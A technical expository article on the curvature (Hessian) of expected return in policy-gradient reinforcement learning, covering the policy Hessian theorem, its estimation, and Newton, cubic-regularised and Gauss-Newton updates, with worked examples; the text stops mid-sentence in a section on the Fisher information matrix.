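# The Hessian of Expected Return: Curvature and Conservative Policy Updates in Reinforcement Learning

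## Expected return as a function of policy parameters

In reinforcement learning, the Hessian of expected return is the matrix of second derivatives of an agent's average total reward with respect to the parameters of its policy. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the parameters are the numbers that define the rule, often the weights of a neural network. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to raise the average reward. The first derivatives give the direction in which the reward rises fastest. The second derivatives measure how quickly the first derivatives change as the parameters change, so they affect how large a change a training algorithm can make without lowering the average reward.

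### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state. The process is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. For a walking robot, the state might hold joint angles and speeds, the actions might be motor torques, and the reward might be the distance covered in one step.

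A stochastic policy π_θ(a|s) assigns a probability to every action in every state. Here θ is the list of all the policy's parameters, so for a network with a million weights, θ is a point in a million-dimensional space. Randomness lets the agent try actions it does not yet favour, and it makes behaviour vary smoothly with θ. By contrast, when a method estimates the value of each action and always takes the highest, an arbitrarily small change in one estimate can switch the action, as Sutton, McAllester and colleagues point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

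The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value. Discounting also keeps the sum finite, since rewards no larger than R in size can never add up to more than R/(1−γ), which is 100R in this case. The expected return J(θ) is the average of this sum over starting states, the policy's random choices and the random transitions:

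J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The expected return J maps the policy parameters to a single number, like the height of a landscape at a point on a map. The agent has no formula for J because it doesn't know the transition probabilities or the reward function in advance. It can only run the policy and observe the rewards it receives.

### Values, advantages and visited states

Three further functions break J down by state and action. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Because V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) under the policy, the advantages in any state average to zero under the policy (Furmston and Lever, 2015, *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision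 Processes*).

Suppose a robot reaches a junction that it passes only once. Turning left leads to an expected return of 10 and turning right to 4. If the policy picks each with probability one half, then V = 7, and the advantages are +3 for left and −3 for right. If training raises the probability of left to 0.9 without changing what the robot does after the junction, V rises to 9.4 and the advantages become +0.6 and −5.4. Turning left still has an expected return of 10, but its advantage is smaller because the policy's average return is now closer to 10.

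Some states matter more to J than others because the policy reaches them sooner or more often. The discounted state distribution records this:

ρ_θ(s) = Σ_t γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s at time t)

These weights sum to 1/(1−γ) over all states. Other texts, such as *An Analysis of Measure-Valued Derivatives for Policy Gradients* (2022), multiply them by 1−γ to form a probability distribution. The formulas here use the unnormalised weights. The weights have the subscript θ because the states the agent visits depend on the policy.

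### The policy gradient theorem

That dependence looks like an obstacle to computing the gradient. A small change in θ alters the action probabilities, which the learner knows, but it also alters which states the agent visits, and this depends on an environment that the learner does not know. Sutton and colleagues proved that the second effect needs no separate term. Their policy gradient theorem, in the discounted form, states that

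g = ∇J(θ) = Σ_s ρ_θ(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s) Q(s,a)

The policy gradient theorem contains no derivative of ρ_θ. Its proof applies the product rule to V(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q(s,a), which gives one part with the change in the action probabilities and another with the change in Q. The immediate reward and the transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so Q(s,a) can change only through the values of the next states. Substituting the same expression for those values, and again for the states after them, repeats the first part one step later each time, multiplied by another factor of γ. Grouping these terms by state gives the weights ρ_θ(s). The theorem therefore gives the exact gradient at the current θ, but a finite step also changes which states the agent visits, and the weights ρ_θ(s) do not reflect that change.

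The formula is an average over the states and actions that the current policy produces, so the learner can estimate it by running the policy. The simplest estimator, REINFORCE, collects a batch of runs and multiplies each run's total return by the sum of ∇log π_θ(a|s) over its steps. Actions that occurred in high-return runs become more likely.

The learner may also subtract a baseline from the return without biasing the estimate, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) gives the advantage, and *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) recommends using it in place of Q as a common way to reduce the variance of the estimate. At the junction, for example, suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of turning left to 1/(1+e^−θ), with θ = 0 for even odds. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for left and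 −0.5 for right. With Q, a left turn gives the estimate 0.5 × 10 = 5 and a right turn gives −0.5 × 4 = −2. These average to the correct slope of 1.5, but each is far off and one has the wrong sign. With the advantages +3 and −3, both turns give 1.5.

The learner then updates the parameters by

θ_new = θ + αg

where the positive number α is the step size. Furmston and Lever note that an update of this kind raises the expected return provided that α is small enough. How small that is depends on the shape of J around θ, and in common practice engineers pick α by hand and keep it fixed throughout training.

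### Measuring a change in behaviour

The distance that θ has moved is a poor guide to how much the agent's behavior has changed. Researchers usually measure that change with the KL divergence, which for old action probabilities p and new ones q is the sum over actions of p·ln(p/q). It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is about 0.02 for a new policy of (0.6, 0.4) and about 0.51 for one of (0.9, 0.1). Swapping old and new in the second case gives about 0.37, which is why OpenAI's tutorial page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* describes the KL divergence as something like a distance but not exactly one.

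The same page contains a warning that, with plain gradient steps, two policies whose parameters look close can perform very differently, and a single bad step can make performance collapse. This is compatible with the smoothness that Sutton and colleagues valued. Smoothness guarantees that a small enough change in θ has a small effect, but it doesn't specify how small the change must be.

### What a bad update costs

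A policy gradient method collects its dataset inside the training loop, whereas in supervised learning such as image classification the dataset exists outside it, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. If an image classifier takes a bad training step, the next batch still contains the same kind of labelled pictures, and the errors on them push the weights back. After a bad policy update, the policy visits worse states and tries fewer useful actions, and the next gradient estimate uses only that experience.

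Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this a vicious circle and reproduce it with an agent that chooses repeatedly between two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The agent learns by the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient according to how strongly the parameters affect behaviour, and it subtracts a baseline of −1 from each reward. With that baseline, even the worse arm yields 0 − (−1) = +1, so pulling either arm makes the agent more likely to pull it again. An unlucky start can leave the agent pulling the better arm so rarely that it never gathers the evidence to recover. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, the agent ended on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

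These percentages should not be generalised to ordinary training, because Chung and colleagues chose a bad baseline to expose the problem. They also report a convergence result in favour of the ordinary policy gradient. But their remedy supports the diagnosis that the circle depends on the learner getting its data from its own policy. When they made the agent sample every arm with sufficient probability whatever its current policy, the constructed examples converged to the best arm for any baseline.

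An engineer who notices that an update has done damage in a simulator can reload the earlier parameters and lose only computing time. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) addresses the harder case in which no reliable simulator exists and learning must happen, or at least finish, on the actual system. Its examples include a manufacturing plant, a road with traffic and a stock market. Every intermediate policy then acts on real machines, people or money, and restoring the old parameters does not undo the harm already done.

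### Three meanings of safety

"Safe" training can mean at least three different things.

One requirement is that the expected return never falls from one policy to the next. Papini and colleagues adopt this requirement, called monotonic improvement, and assume that the reward fully accounts for any damage the agent could do. If the first policy is acceptable, all later ones are too. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead oscillate in performance on the way to a good policy. The guarantee that Papini and colleagues derive holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the learner sees only samples.

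A second meaning is that the update keeps a separate safety cost under a limit. For example, a delivery robot's reward might count parcels delivered, and its cost might count collisions. An update that raises deliveries from 40 to 44 a day and collisions from one to three satisfies monotonic improvement but breaks a limit of two collisions a day. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) makes the general point that maximising expected return does not by itself account for the safety of intermediate decisions or the risks of exploration. Researchers often write the second requirement as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds the cost and its limit to the ordinary Markov decision process.

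Under the third meaning, only the final, deployed policy has to be safe. This suits training in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody, but the difficulty is then whether the policy remains safe when transferred to the real world.

The meanings of "safe" overlap because they combine a choice of signal (reward or a separate cost) with a choice of period (all of training or only its end). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), for example, defines the goal as high reward with safety constraints satisfied during both training and deployment. It seems best to check which signal and period any "safe" algorithm covers. J is also an average, so a policy with a higher expected return, or an expected cost below its limit, can still have disastrous episodes.

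### What a second derivative adds to a slope

All of these requirements depend on predicting what an update will do before making it. The gradient supplies a first prediction. With a single parameter, moving it by a small amount Δ changes J by roughly J′(θ)Δ, and the error of this estimate is of order Δ², as Dive into Deep Learning's *Gradient Descent* shows for a general smooth function. The second derivative supplies the missing term:

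J(θ + Δ) ≈ J(θ) + J′(θ)Δ + ½J″(θ)Δ²

Two expected-return functions can have the same slope at a point but different curvature, as a one-step task shows. The agent draws a number a from a normal distribution with mean θ and fixed width, and θ starts at 0. In the first version of the task, the reward is −(a − 3)², so the agent should aim for 3. In the second, the reward is −6(a − 0.5)², so the target is 0.5 and the penalty for missing by a given distance is six times as large. At θ = 0, the expected return has a slope of 6 in both versions, but its second derivative is −2 in the first and −12 in the second.

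| Change in θ | Gain that the slope predicts | Actual gain, J″ = −2 | Actual gain, J″ = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 6.75 | −4.5 |

A learner that uses only the gradient cannot tell the two tasks apart. With a step size of 0.25, it moves θ by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 in both. In one task, expected return rises by three quarters of the amount predicted from the slope, while in the other it falls below its starting value.

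The formula is exact here because both returns are quadratic in θ. In general J″ varies with θ, so the prediction again becomes less accurate over longer steps. J″ can also be positive, in which case the slope underestimates the gain. For a policy with n parameters, the second derivative becomes the n × n matrix H, with one entry for every pair of parameters. The correction to the gradient's prediction for a change vector Δ is then ½ΔᵀHΔ.

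## The second derivative of return and its formula

The entry in row i and column j of the Hessian H is ∂²J/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. A diagonal entry is the curvature of J when one parameter moves and the others stay fixed. An off-diagonal entry is the rate at which the slope along θᵢ changes as θⱼ moves. If the second derivatives are continuous, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so H is symmetric. H is defined only where J has second derivatives, and in some control tasks J lacks them at some values of θ.

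Adding the correction ½ΔᵀHΔ to the gradient's prediction gives the second-order Taylor expansion of J:

J(θ + Δ) ≈ J(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The expansion treats H as constant, so its error depends on how fast H changes. If moving the parameters by a distance ‖Δ‖ never changes H by more than M‖Δ‖, the error is at most (M/6)‖Δ‖³. Halving the step divides this bound by eight but the curvature term by only four, so for short enough steps the expansion is more accurate than the gradient alone. Sun, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization*, build a training algorithm on the cubic bound.

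### Eigenvalues and directional curvature

An update moves all the parameters at once, so the curvature along the update is often the useful quantity. For a direction d of length 1, the directional curvature is dᵀHd. Moving a distance t along d changes J by about t·gᵀd + ½t²·dᵀHd.

A symmetric n × n matrix has n mutually perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₙ, its eigenvectors, for which Hvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. The number λᵢ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the directional curvature along vᵢ. In any other direction the curvature is a weighted average of the eigenvalues:

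dᵀHd = Σᵢ λᵢ(dᵀvᵢ)²

The weights add up to 1, so the curvature in any direction lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue is negative, H is negative definite and J curves downward in all directions. H is indefinite if some eigenvalues are positive and others negative.

For example, suppose a robot passes two junctions and earns a reward of 1 only if it turns the right way at both. It has a separate parameter for each junction, and the probability of a right turn is p₁ = 1/(1+e^−θ₁) at one and p₂ = 1/(1+e^−θ₂) at the other, so J = p₁p₂. When both parameters are 0, J = 0.25. Both diagonal entries of H are 0 because J has no curvature when only one parameter changes. The two off-diagonal entries are 0.0625, so the diagonal alone does not show the curvature of J. The eigenvalue is 0.0625 in the direction that raises both parameters equally, and raising them slightly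 in this direction increases J by more than the slope predicts. The eigenvalue is −0.0625 in the direction that raises one parameter and lowers the other equally, and moving in this direction reduces J.

### Deriving the policy Hessian theorem

The policy gradient theorem gives the first derivatives of J without requiring the unknown transition probabilities, and a similar calculation gives the second derivatives.

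Take the first steps of a run, from step 0 to step t, and let P be their joint probability. P is a product of the starting-state probability, the transition probabilities and the action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The gradient of log P is therefore a sum over the actions taken so far:

S_t = ∇log π_θ(a₀|s₀) + … + ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

Writing P as e^(log P) and differentiating twice gives ∇²P = P(∇²log P + ∇log P ∇log Pᵀ). Multiplying by the discounted reward at step t and adding up over all runs and steps then gives

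H = E[ Σ_t γᵗ r_t ( Σ_{k≤t} ∇²log π_θ(a_k|s_k) + S_t S_tᵀ ) ]

The unknown transition probabilities have dropped out, apart from their effect on which runs occur.

The rest is regrouping. In the part with ∇²log π, step k appears alongside every reward from step k onwards, and the expected sum of those rewards is Q(s_k,a_k) times γᵏ. The product S_t S_tᵀ pairs every step with every other step and with itself. Pairs of a step with itself again collect the later rewards into Q. Where an earlier step k meets later steps, the sum over the later steps of ∇log π times the rewards that follow is the gradient of Q(s_k,a_k), by the same argument that proves the policy gradient theorem. The result is

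H = H₁ + H₂ + H₁₂ + H₁₂ᵀ

H₁ = Σ_s ρ_θ(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ

H₂ = Σ_s ρ_θ(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇²log π_θ(a|s)

H₁₂ = Σ_s ρ_θ(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)ᵀ

Furmston and Lever call this the policy Hessian theorem and trace the expansion to work by Kakade and to Baxter and Bartlett's *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001).

### What the terms measure

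H₁ is large for parameters that strongly affect the probabilities of valuable actions. A fixed increase in log π multiplies the probability π by a fixed factor, so each successive increase adds more to π than the last, which curves J upward where Q is positive.

H₂ contains the curvature of log π. A log-probability cannot rise above 0, and for many common policies it flattens as the action becomes more likely. Where Q is positive, this flattening curves J downward.

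The cross term H₁₂ multiplies the change in the policy now by the change in the value of later states. Suppose an update makes a robot more likely to go through a door and also better at the job in the room behind it. The gradient includes the extra visits, weighted by the room's old value, and the better work, weighted by the old frequency of visits. It omits the added gain from doing better work on the extra visits, which the cross terms supply. If the robot instead visits the room more often but works worse there, the cross terms are negative.

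Differentiating the policy gradient formula directly shows the same thing. The formula contains the state weights ρ_θ(s), the action probabilities and Q, so the product rule gives three parts. Differentiating the action-probability factor gives H₁ + H₂, and differentiating Q gives H₁₂, so the remaining part, H₁₂ᵀ, must come from differentiating ρ_θ. The gradient at the current θ can be computed without accounting for the shift in visited states, but the second-order prediction depends on it.

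### One decision and two decisions

The smallest example has one decision. The agent takes the right action with probability p = 1/(1+e^−θ) and receives 1 for it and 0 otherwise, so J = p. Since dp/dθ = p(1−p), the slope is p(1−p) and

H = p(1−p)(1−2p)

The curvature is 0.072 at p = 0.1, where J is rising and getting steeper. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and −0.072 at p = 0.9, where J is levelling off below its maximum of 1.

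The theorem gives the same result. The gradient ∇log π is 1−p for the right action and −p for the wrong one, and ∇²log π is −p(1−p) for both. Only the right action has a nonzero Q, which is 1, so H₁ = p(1−p)² and H₂ = −p²(1−p). The cross terms are 0 because there is no later state, and H₁ + H₂ equals the formula above.

Now let the agent need two right decisions in a row, with the same θ behind both. A wrong first choice ends the run with nothing, and there is no discounting. Then J = p² and

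H = 2p²(1−p)(2−3p)

which is 0.125 at p = 0.5. In the theorem, the first decision has Q = p for the right action, because the agent must still get the second one right. The agent reaches the second decision with probability p, and there Q = 1. Each decision adds p²(1−p)² to H₁ and −p³(1−p) to H₂. For the cross term, the only Q that depends on θ is the Q = p of a right first choice, whose derivative is p(1−p). Multiplying by the probability p and by ∇log π = 1−p gives H₁₂ = p²(1−p)², and its transpose is the same number.

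| Term | One decision | At p = 0.5 | Two decisions | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | p(1−p)² | 0.125 | 2p²(1−p)² | 0.125 |
| H₂ | −p²(1−p) | −0.125 | −2p³(1−p) | −0.125 |
| H₁₂ + H₁₂ᵀ | 0 | 0 | 2p²(1−p)² | 0.125 |
| H | p(1−p)(1−2p) | 0 | 2p²(1−p)(2−3p) | 0.125 |

At p = 0.5, H₁ and H₂ cancel in both cases, so all the curvature of the two-decision task comes from the cross terms. This curvature, 0.125, also agrees with the result for the robot at the two junctions. Raising one shared parameter by 1 has the same effect as raising both separate parameters by 1. That move has squared length 2 and lies along the direction with eigenvalue 0.0625, so the curvature is 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125.

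The effect is larger in longer tasks. If the agent needs m right decisions in a row, then J = pᵐ, and at p = 0.5 the ratio of H to J is m(m−1)/4. That is 0.5 for two decisions and 22.5 for ten. Since m(m−1) is the number of ordered pairs of different decisions, the curvature relative to the return grows roughly with the square of the task's length. At p = 0.5, the cross terms account for all of this curvature. A single mistake does less damage in some long tasks, but the example shows that analysing the policy one step at a time can badly understate curvature.

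### The advantage form

H₁ and H₂ both depend on the overall level of reward. If the rewards in the one-decision task are 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, J rises by 10 everywhere and its curvature stays the same. At p = 0.5, however, H₁ goes from 0.125 to 2.625 and H₂ from −0.125 to −2.625. Their sum is still 0, but the terms that cancel are now 21 times as large.

The remedy is to write Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a). The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their second derivatives sum to 0:

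Σ_a π_θ(a|s) [ ∇²log π_θ(a|s) + ∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ ] = 0

V(s) does not depend on the action, so its contribution to H₁ exactly cancels its contribution to H₂, as Furmston and Lever (2013), in *Convergence Analysis of the Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, point out. What remains is

H = A₁ + A₂ + H₁₂ + H₁₂ᵀ

where A₁ and A₂ are H₁ and H₂ with the advantage A(s,a) in place of Q(s,a). In the table, the sum of the first two rows is A₁ + A₂.

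A₂ is also 0 for policies where ∇²log π is the same for every action in a state, because the advantages average to 0 under the policy. This is true of softmax policies with linear scores, where π_θ(a|s) is proportional to e^(θᵀφ(s,a)) for a fixed list of features φ. It is also true of normal distributions over actions with a mean linear in θ and a fixed variance. The two worked examples use softmax policies of this kind. For a neural network policy, ∇²log π generally depends on the action, because the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights differ from one action to another.

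### When terms have a fixed sign or vanish

If no reward is negative, Q is never negative, and H₁ has no negative eigenvalues. If, in addition, log π is concave in θ or ∇²log π is the same for all actions in a state, H₂ has no positive eigenvalues. These conditions don't guarantee the same for A₁ and A₂, because advantages can be positive or negative.

The cross terms on their own can also have either sign, but H₁ + H₁₂ + H₁₂ᵀ cannot have a negative eigenvalue when rewards are non-negative. The sum is the average of γᵗ r_t S_t S_tᵀ, and the outer product of a vector with itself has no negative eigenvalues. Furmston and Barber (2012), in *A Unifying Perspective of Parametric Policy Search Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, split H into this sum, which contains all the products of first derivatives, and H₂. With non-negative rewards, any downward curvature of J must therefore come from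 H₂. This reflects the decomposition more than the task, because adding a constant to the reward changes H₂ but not H.

The cross terms vanish everywhere if each run has a single decision, since Q is then the immediate reward and does not depend on θ. In longer tasks they can vanish at a local optimum. H₁₂ contains the gradients of later states' values, so it is 0 if θ is a stationary point of every state's value, not only of the average J.

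Furmston and Lever prove that this happens when the agent keeps returning to every state and the policy class is "value consistent", which means roughly that no parameter change improves one state at the expense of another. A policy with separate parameters for each state is always value consistent. Furmston and Lever illustrate the condition with two small mazes in which the agent perceives only the adjacent walls, so several squares look identical. In one maze, a hallway, the identical-looking squares all have the same best action. At a distance of about 0.003 from the optimum in parameter space, A₁ was roughly 600 times as large as the cross terms. In the other maze, two of the identical-looking squares require a move up and the third requires a move down. The cross terms did not vanish in that maze, and at the optimum they were larger than A₁.

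A network that shares its weights among all states is closer to the second maze, because changes for one state affect others. Furmston and Lever expect, but do not prove, that the cross terms are small near an optimum whenever the policy class is rich enough. The two-decision example shows that these terms can make up all of H far from an optimum, where most training takes place.

### Estimating H from sampled runs

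The expectation that led to the theorem can also be used to estimate the Hessian. The learner runs its policy, computes the bracket Σ∇²log π + S_t S_tᵀ at each step, weights it by the discounted reward, and averages over runs. Statisticians call this a likelihood-ratio estimator because it uses derivatives of log-probabilities and needs no model of the environment. It is unbiased apart from the error of cutting off runs at a finite length T.

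An older version of the formula, which Sun and colleagues credit to Maniyar and colleagues, gives much noisier estimates because it replaces one of the two factors in S_t S_tᵀ with the sum over the entire run. The extra terms pair a reward with actions that the agent takes after receiving it. Those actions cannot affect the reward, so the terms average to zero, but they still add random noise to the estimate from each run. Without them, the size of the estimate has an upper bound that does not grow with T.

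Even a careful estimator of H is usually noisier than an estimator of g. For example, suppose a one-step task has reward −(a − 3)² and the action is drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ = 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The true slope is 6 and the true second derivative is −2. A single run estimates the slope with a standard deviation of about 91 and the second derivative with a standard deviation of about 1,300. To reduce the standard error to the size of the true value, the learner needs about 230 runs for the slope and over 400,000 for the second derivative. The slope estimate contains ∇log π, which equals (a − θ) divided by the variance of the action distribution. The curvature estimate contains the square of ∇log π, so a small standard deviation or a large ∇log π increases its noise more.

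A baseline helps here as it does for the gradient. Subtracting the average reward, about −9, cuts the two standard deviations to about 8.5 and 190. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) proves that a constant baseline does not bias an estimator of this form, which multiplies the reward by uuᵀ − I for a random normal vector u. The average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix I, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero. Even with the baseline, the learner in this example needs about 9,000 runs to estimate the curvature and 2 to estimate the slope.

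For longer tasks, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization*, derive upper bounds on the two variances. Let R bound the rewards, G the typical size of ∇log π and B the typical size of ∇²log π. Their bounds are

- gradient: G²R²/(1−γ)³
- Hessian: T⁴G⁴R²/(1−γ)² + B²R²/(1−γ)⁴

With γ = 0.99, T = 100 and the other constants equal to 1, the bound is 10⁶ for the gradient and about 10¹² for the Hessian. These are worst cases. The factor T⁴ overstates the problem, since Liu and colleagues note that discarding the terms that pair rewards with later actions removes the dependence on T. The fourth power of G remains, and it comes from the same source as the squared ∇log π in the one-step task.

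### Hessian-vector products

A policy with a million parameters has an H with a million million entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. Most algorithms that use H never compute it in full. They compute the product Hv for one vector v, which has only a million entries. For a single run, the estimate of Hv is

Σ_t γᵗ r_t [ ∇(S_tᵀv) + S_t(S_tᵀv) ]

where v stays constant during the differentiation. S_tᵀv is a single number, so the software that computes gradients of neural networks can differentiate it in the ordinary way. The memory needed falls from the order of n² to the order of n, as Sun and colleagues note, and *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) puts the computing time per run at the order of T times n. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) offers a cheaper substitute for the part with second derivatives: compute an ordinary gradient at two points slightly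 apart along v and divide the difference by the distance. The same approach carries over to tasks without discounting. The algorithm in *Order-Optimal Regret with Novel Policy Gradient Approaches in Infinite-Horizon Average Reward MDPs* (2024), where the objective is the average reward per step, also needs only the product.

The curvature along a proposed update d is dᵀHd, the dot product of d with Hd, so finding it takes only one Hessian-vector product. Liu and colleagues use two products per update, one with the current gradient and one with the previous parameter change. From these they build a quadratic model of J on the plane spanned by the two vectors, then choose the model's best point within a fixed distance of the current parameters. The method takes little computation because it measures curvature only in that plane, and its guarantee about curvature is limited to the same plane.

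Several of these algorithms instead use Hv to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. When the parameters change by Δ, the gradient changes by H̄Δ, where H̄ is the average of H along the line from the old parameters to the new ones. A learner can therefore update its old gradient estimate by adding an estimate of H̄Δ, then combine the result with a new gradient estimate. The alternative is to reweight old runs by how likely the new policy is to produce them, but Sun and colleagues warn that these weights can grow exponentially with the distance between the two parameter vectors.

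### Newton's method

If H were exact and J quadratic, the learner could jump to the best parameters in one step. Newton's method moves to the point where the slope of the quadratic model is zero:

Δ = −H⁻¹g

In the two one-step tasks whose slope at θ = 0 was 6 and whose second derivatives were −2 and −12, the Newton steps are 6/2 = 3 and 6/12 = 0.5, and both reach the maximum exactly. Near a smooth maximum of a general function, Newton's method converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. It also gives equivalent updates after any linear change of parameters, so the choice of units does not matter.

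Researchers nevertheless rarely apply Newton's method to policies unmodified. The most serious problem is that H is often indefinite. Newton's method steps toward a point of zero slope, whether that point is a maximum, a minimum or a saddle. In the two-decision task at p = 0.5, g = 0.25 and H = 0.125, so the Newton step is −2. This step lowers p to about 0.12 and the expected return from 0.25 to about 0.014. The positive gradient correctly indicates that the parameter should increase, but the Newton step −g/H is negative because H is also positive. With a separate parameter for each decision, H has one positive and one negative eigenvalue at that point, and the Newton step again lowers both parameters by 2.

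Solving for the step by standard methods also takes computing time proportional to n³, on top of the memory for H. Inverting a noisy estimate of H magnifies errors in the directions where the true curvature is close to zero. For example, if the learner estimates an eigenvalue of −0.01 as +0.01, the step along its eigenvector reverses.

These problems explain why there have been few attempts to use H in training. According to Furmston and Lever, Baxter and Bartlett extended their gradient algorithm to a Newton method but reported no experiments with it. As of 2015, Furmston and Lever knew of only two other attempts to use second-order information from H.

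Cubic regularisation keeps the full H and changes the use of it. In terms of return, the learner picks the Δ that maximises

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − (M/6)‖Δ‖³

The last term bounds the error of the Taylor expansion. If M is large enough, any step that improves the model improves J by at least as much. In the two-decision task, M = 0.21 is large enough, and the step from p = 0.5 becomes about +2.25 instead of −2. The return rises to 0.82, above the model's guaranteed 0.73. The guarantee depends on accurate estimates of g and H and on a value for M that the learner seldom knows. Sun and colleagues tested their version, which also reduces noise by carrying gradients forward, on CartPole-v1, a standard simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. It reached higher returns with less variation than an earlier cubic method given the same number of samples. CartPole is among the easiest tasks in the field, so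 the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform with large policies.

### Gauss-Newton methods

The Gauss-Newton method comes from curve fitting, where it drops a part of the Hessian of the squared error that is hard to handle and keeps a part whose sign is known. Furmston and Lever construct two analogues for policies. One keeps A₁ + A₂ and drops the cross terms, which are the hardest to estimate because they involve the unknown gradient of Q. Near an optimum of a value-consistent policy, this method behaves like Newton's method. Elsewhere, A₁ + A₂ can be indefinite, so the update can lower the return. In the two-decision task, A₁ + A₂ is 0 at p = 0.5, so the update is undefined there.

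The other analogue keeps only H₂:

Δ = −αH₂⁻¹g

When H₂ is negative definite, the return has a positive slope along −H₂⁻¹g, so a small enough step in that direction raises the return. Close to an optimum where H is negative definite, any constant step size α between 0 and 2 leads to convergence, so choosing α does not require knowing the curvature. At p = 0.5 in the two-decision task, H₂ = −0.125 and the step for α = 1 is +2, whereas the Newton step is −2. The step of +2 raises the expected return from 0.25 to about 0.78.

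Apart from its sign, H₂ differs from the Fisher information matrix only in the weight Q(s,a). Furmston and Barber consider this weight a benefit because it includes information about reward. It also makes the method sensitive to the level of reward, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In the one-decision task at p = 0.5, changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 11 and 10 shrinks the step from 2 to about 0.1. Furmston and Lever assume non-negative rewards. A designer can always satisfy this assumption by adding a constant to the rewards, but a large constant slows learning.

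In Furmston and Lever's experiments with a simulated three-jointed arm, which searched for the best step length at every update, the H₂ method needed about 310 updates, compared with about 3,700 for plain gradient ascent. The natural gradient, which uses the Fisher matrix in place of H₂, needed about 200. On Tetris with a 10 × 10 board, the H₂ method beat both plain gradient ascent and the natural gradient, but a version that needs less computation because it keeps only the diagonal of H₂ did no better than the natural gradient. On a pole-balancing task, both Gauss-Newton methods learned faster than the alternatives and ended with better policies. The learner in that experiment returned to its previous parameters whenever its estimate of the return had fallen, so the results do not show how often an update would have made the policy worse without this safeguard.

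In the most telling comparison, a simulated robot arm must swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. The arm's whole movement counts as one action, so the cross terms are zero and the method that keeps A₁ + A₂ is the same as Newton's method, except that Furmston and Lever ignored the entries linking the average movement to its random variation. This method never learned the catch, and neither did plain gradient ascent or the natural gradient at the step sizes they tried. The H₂ method learned it in 45 of 50 runs, and expectation maximisation, a related algorithm that needs no step size, learned it in 36. The policy had 140 parameters and each update used at most 150 sampled movements, which is little data for estimating a matrix of second derivatives. The experiment does not separate the effect of noise from that of indefinite curvature, and the policy was far smaller than the networks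 in current use.

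## Curvature of return and sensitivity of behaviour

The natural gradient needed fewer updates than the H₂ method on the simulated three-jointed arm, even though it uses the Fisher information matrix F, which contains no information about reward. F describes how much the agent's action probabilities change when the parameters change, whereas H describes the curvature of the expected return. Either matrix can be large where the other is zero, although writers on policy optimisation often treat F as an approximation to H.

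### The Fisher information matrix

The vector ∇log π_θ(a|s) gives the proportional change in the probability of action a per unit change in each parameter. The Fisher information matrix averages the products of these changes over the states and actions that the policy produces:

F = Σ_s w(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ

Here w(s) is the state weight ρ_θ(s), scaled so that the weights sum to 1 over all states. Furmston and Lever use ρ_θ(s) itself, which multiplies F by a constant but does not change its eigenvectors.

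For any direction d, dᵀFd is the average of (dᵀ∇log π)², which cannot be negative, so F has no negative eigenvalues. It can have eigenvalues of zero, in directions where a small move changes no action probability to first order in any state the agent visits.

The formula for F contains no reward term, so F stays the same if the reward function changes but the parameters don't. But F does depend on the environment, as Kakade points out in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001), because the transition probabilities affect how often the agent visits each state.

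### The KL expansion

F also gives the KL divergence between the old policy and a slightly changed one. In a single state, the divergence is the average, under the old policy, of log π_θ(a|s) − log π_{θ+Δ}(a|s). The second-order expansion of the new log-probability is

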